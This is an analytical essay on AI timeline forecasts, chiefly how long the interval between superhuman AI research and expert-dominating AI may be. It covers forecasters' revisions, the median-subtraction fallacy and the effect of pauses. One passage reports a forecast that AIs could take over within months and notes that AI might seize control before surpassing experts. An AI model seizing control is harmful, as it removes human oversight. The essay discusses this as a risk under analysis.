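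The forecasters' probabilities imply a short interval between the Superhuman AI Researcher and top-human-expert-dominating AI. Suppose the Superhuman AI Researcher comes first, and no earlier than January 2027. If top-human-expert-dominating AI then arrives before 2028, the interval is less than a year. The forecasters therefore give at least a 35 to 65 per cent chance of an interval that short. The chance is higher still because the two milestones could also arrive less than a year apart after 2027.

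Aguirre's definitions give different lengths for the same forecast. If AI matches the best experts at nearly everything at the end of 2027, the gap under his 2024 definition will have lasted at least two years, because AI had matched experts at some subset of tasks no later than 2025. Under his 2025 definition, the gap would last about a year at most, because it probably hadn't begun by late 2026.

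### Christiano, Patel, Zvi and the sceptics

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks in November 2026. Zvi reports that Christiano thinks very rapid progress is close, that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that companies should pause until alignment and security are much better. The forecast is striking because Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* had been a standard argument for a slow takeoff. But it doesn't tell us how long the gap will be, because AI could seize control while still worse than experts at many things, or surpass all experts without seizing control.

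Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. These two forecasts allow a gap of a few months to about three years. His claim that automation will compress a great deal of progress into a single year suggests a gap in the lower half of that range.

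Zvi expects a company that has a Superhuman AI Researcher to get "quickly" to AI that can do all white-collar work. He is more cautious about when the gap will start. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Forecasters who disagree about that last step are harder to find in 2026, partly because most sceptics publish dates instead of intervals. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that Ege Erdil has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. He also finds an intelligence explosion implausible. Together these views suggest a gap of years or decades under the 2024 definition, which puts the start of the gap in 2025 or earlier. They imply much less about its length under the 2025 definition, since AI might become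 expert at most tasks late and surpass the best experts soon afterwards.

Scott Alexander, another contributor to *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) that he doesn't know how fast AI will improve itself and doesn't think anyone else does. He says nobody has seen research with far more talent than computing power, so self-improvement could fizzle out or "go vertical". He does forecast a "diffusion gap", but this concerns adoption rather than the time between the two thresholds. He gives even odds that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them.

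### Why two median dates don't give the gap

Many forecasters publish a median date for each milestone, and it is tempting to subtract one from the other. The result can be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | First threshold | Second threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
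| Median | 2030 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates are 11 years apart, but the median gap is one year, and no future has a gap of 11 years. Subtracting the median dates does not give the median gap because the dates come from different futures, B for the first threshold and C for the second.

Subtracting one median date from the other can also understate the median gap. If the three futures were 2027 to 2037, 2036 to 2037 and 2037 to 2047, the median dates would be one year apart, but the median gap would be ten years.

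Averages don't have this problem. In the table, the average dates are 2032⅓ and 2038, and the 5⅔ years between them is also the average gap. But forecasters rarely publish averages, because a few very late dates can dominate them. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 and the average was 2081, even after they excluded everyone who answered "never".

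Lifland's own forecasts from early 2026 show the problem. His median for an Automated Coder was early 2032 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was January 2035, about three years later. Yet his median for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, a higher level still, was only about two years.

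Subtracting one date from the other does give the gap within a single simulation. The Japanese technology writer 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, reports that the default version of the AI Futures model, run with every parameter at Lifland's median, reached an Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, a gap of three years and two months. That run is only one possible future, and Lifland expected the real gap to be shorter.

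Estimating the gap from forecast dates requires knowing which dates for the first threshold go with which dates for the second. In the AI Futures model, early arrival at the first milestone tends to go with a fast takeoff, because the same parameters make automation more powerful before and after that milestone. About 17 per cent of all simulations had a feedback loop at least as strong as in *AI 2027*, compared with 35 per cent of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this pattern was right. He suspected that if AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have accumulated so many chips by then that the final stage could be extremely fast.

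### How earlier forecasts have held up

No AI has reached the second threshold, so nobody has graded a forecast of the gap. Graded forecasts of dates, benchmark scores and the pace of progress are only indirect evidence of who is right about the gap.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast revisions are the best documented. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, by which they now mean top-human-expert-dominating AI. The older figures are partly reconstructed from statements about somewhat different milestones, and the April 2026 figures are approximate.

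| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates earlier by decades, then later by about three or four years in 2025, then earlier again. Some revisions followed new data and others a change of judgement. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their forecasts had hardly changed. A reader pointed out on the AI Futures Project blog that Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of top-human-expert-dominating AI by the end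 of 2027 from 25 to 23 per cent. Three months later, the lowest figure in the group was 35 per cent. Since the forecasts moved this far after one report, they could move back just as quickly after another.

The authors have also graded *AI 2027* itself, and by February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent instead of the predicted 85. The authors later raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) described the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, and several authors had later medians, so their own forecasts were not necessarily wrong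 by as much as the scenario.

The most relevant prediction for the gap was how much AI would speed up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, in the early grading, the authors themselves estimated this speed-up at only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. It objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By November the same group thought that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, but such a reversal within a year shows how poorly anyone could measure the speed-up, on which a short gap depends.

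Other forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions by experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on other questions) of how long a task AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos reached the range of their median predictions in May, when it completed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate.

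When Epoch AI graded a survey of predictions for 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if forecasters' dates were consistently biased, that would not show how long the gap is, because faster progress than expected can bring both thresholds forward by the same amount.

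### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development, and their August forecasts assumed that it would go as fast as technically possible. The Metaculus questions have no such condition, so forecasters should allow for wars, regulation and pauses. Two people with the same views about the technology could therefore give different answers if one used Lifland and colleagues' assumptions and the other answered the Metaculus questions.

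A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes may differ greatly from one that allows for intervention. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that the gap will last less than a year if nobody intervenes, and there is a 40 per cent chance that companies or governments will stop development for at least a year soon after AI crosses the first threshold. If the two are independent, the overall chance of a gap under a year falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent.

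A pause's effect on the gap depends on its timing as much as its length. A two-year pause adds two years to the gap if it begins between the thresholds, but one that begins before the first threshold delays both and may leave the gap unchanged. It could shorten the gap if companies kept buying chips during the pause, for the same reason Kokotajlo expected a fast takeoff after a late start.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, before anyone uses a Superhuman AI Researcher to build its successors. Such a pause would lengthen the gap by its full duration under Aguirre's 2024 definition, because AI is already expert at some tasks. The same would be true under his 2025 definition only if AI had become expert at most tasks before the pause began.
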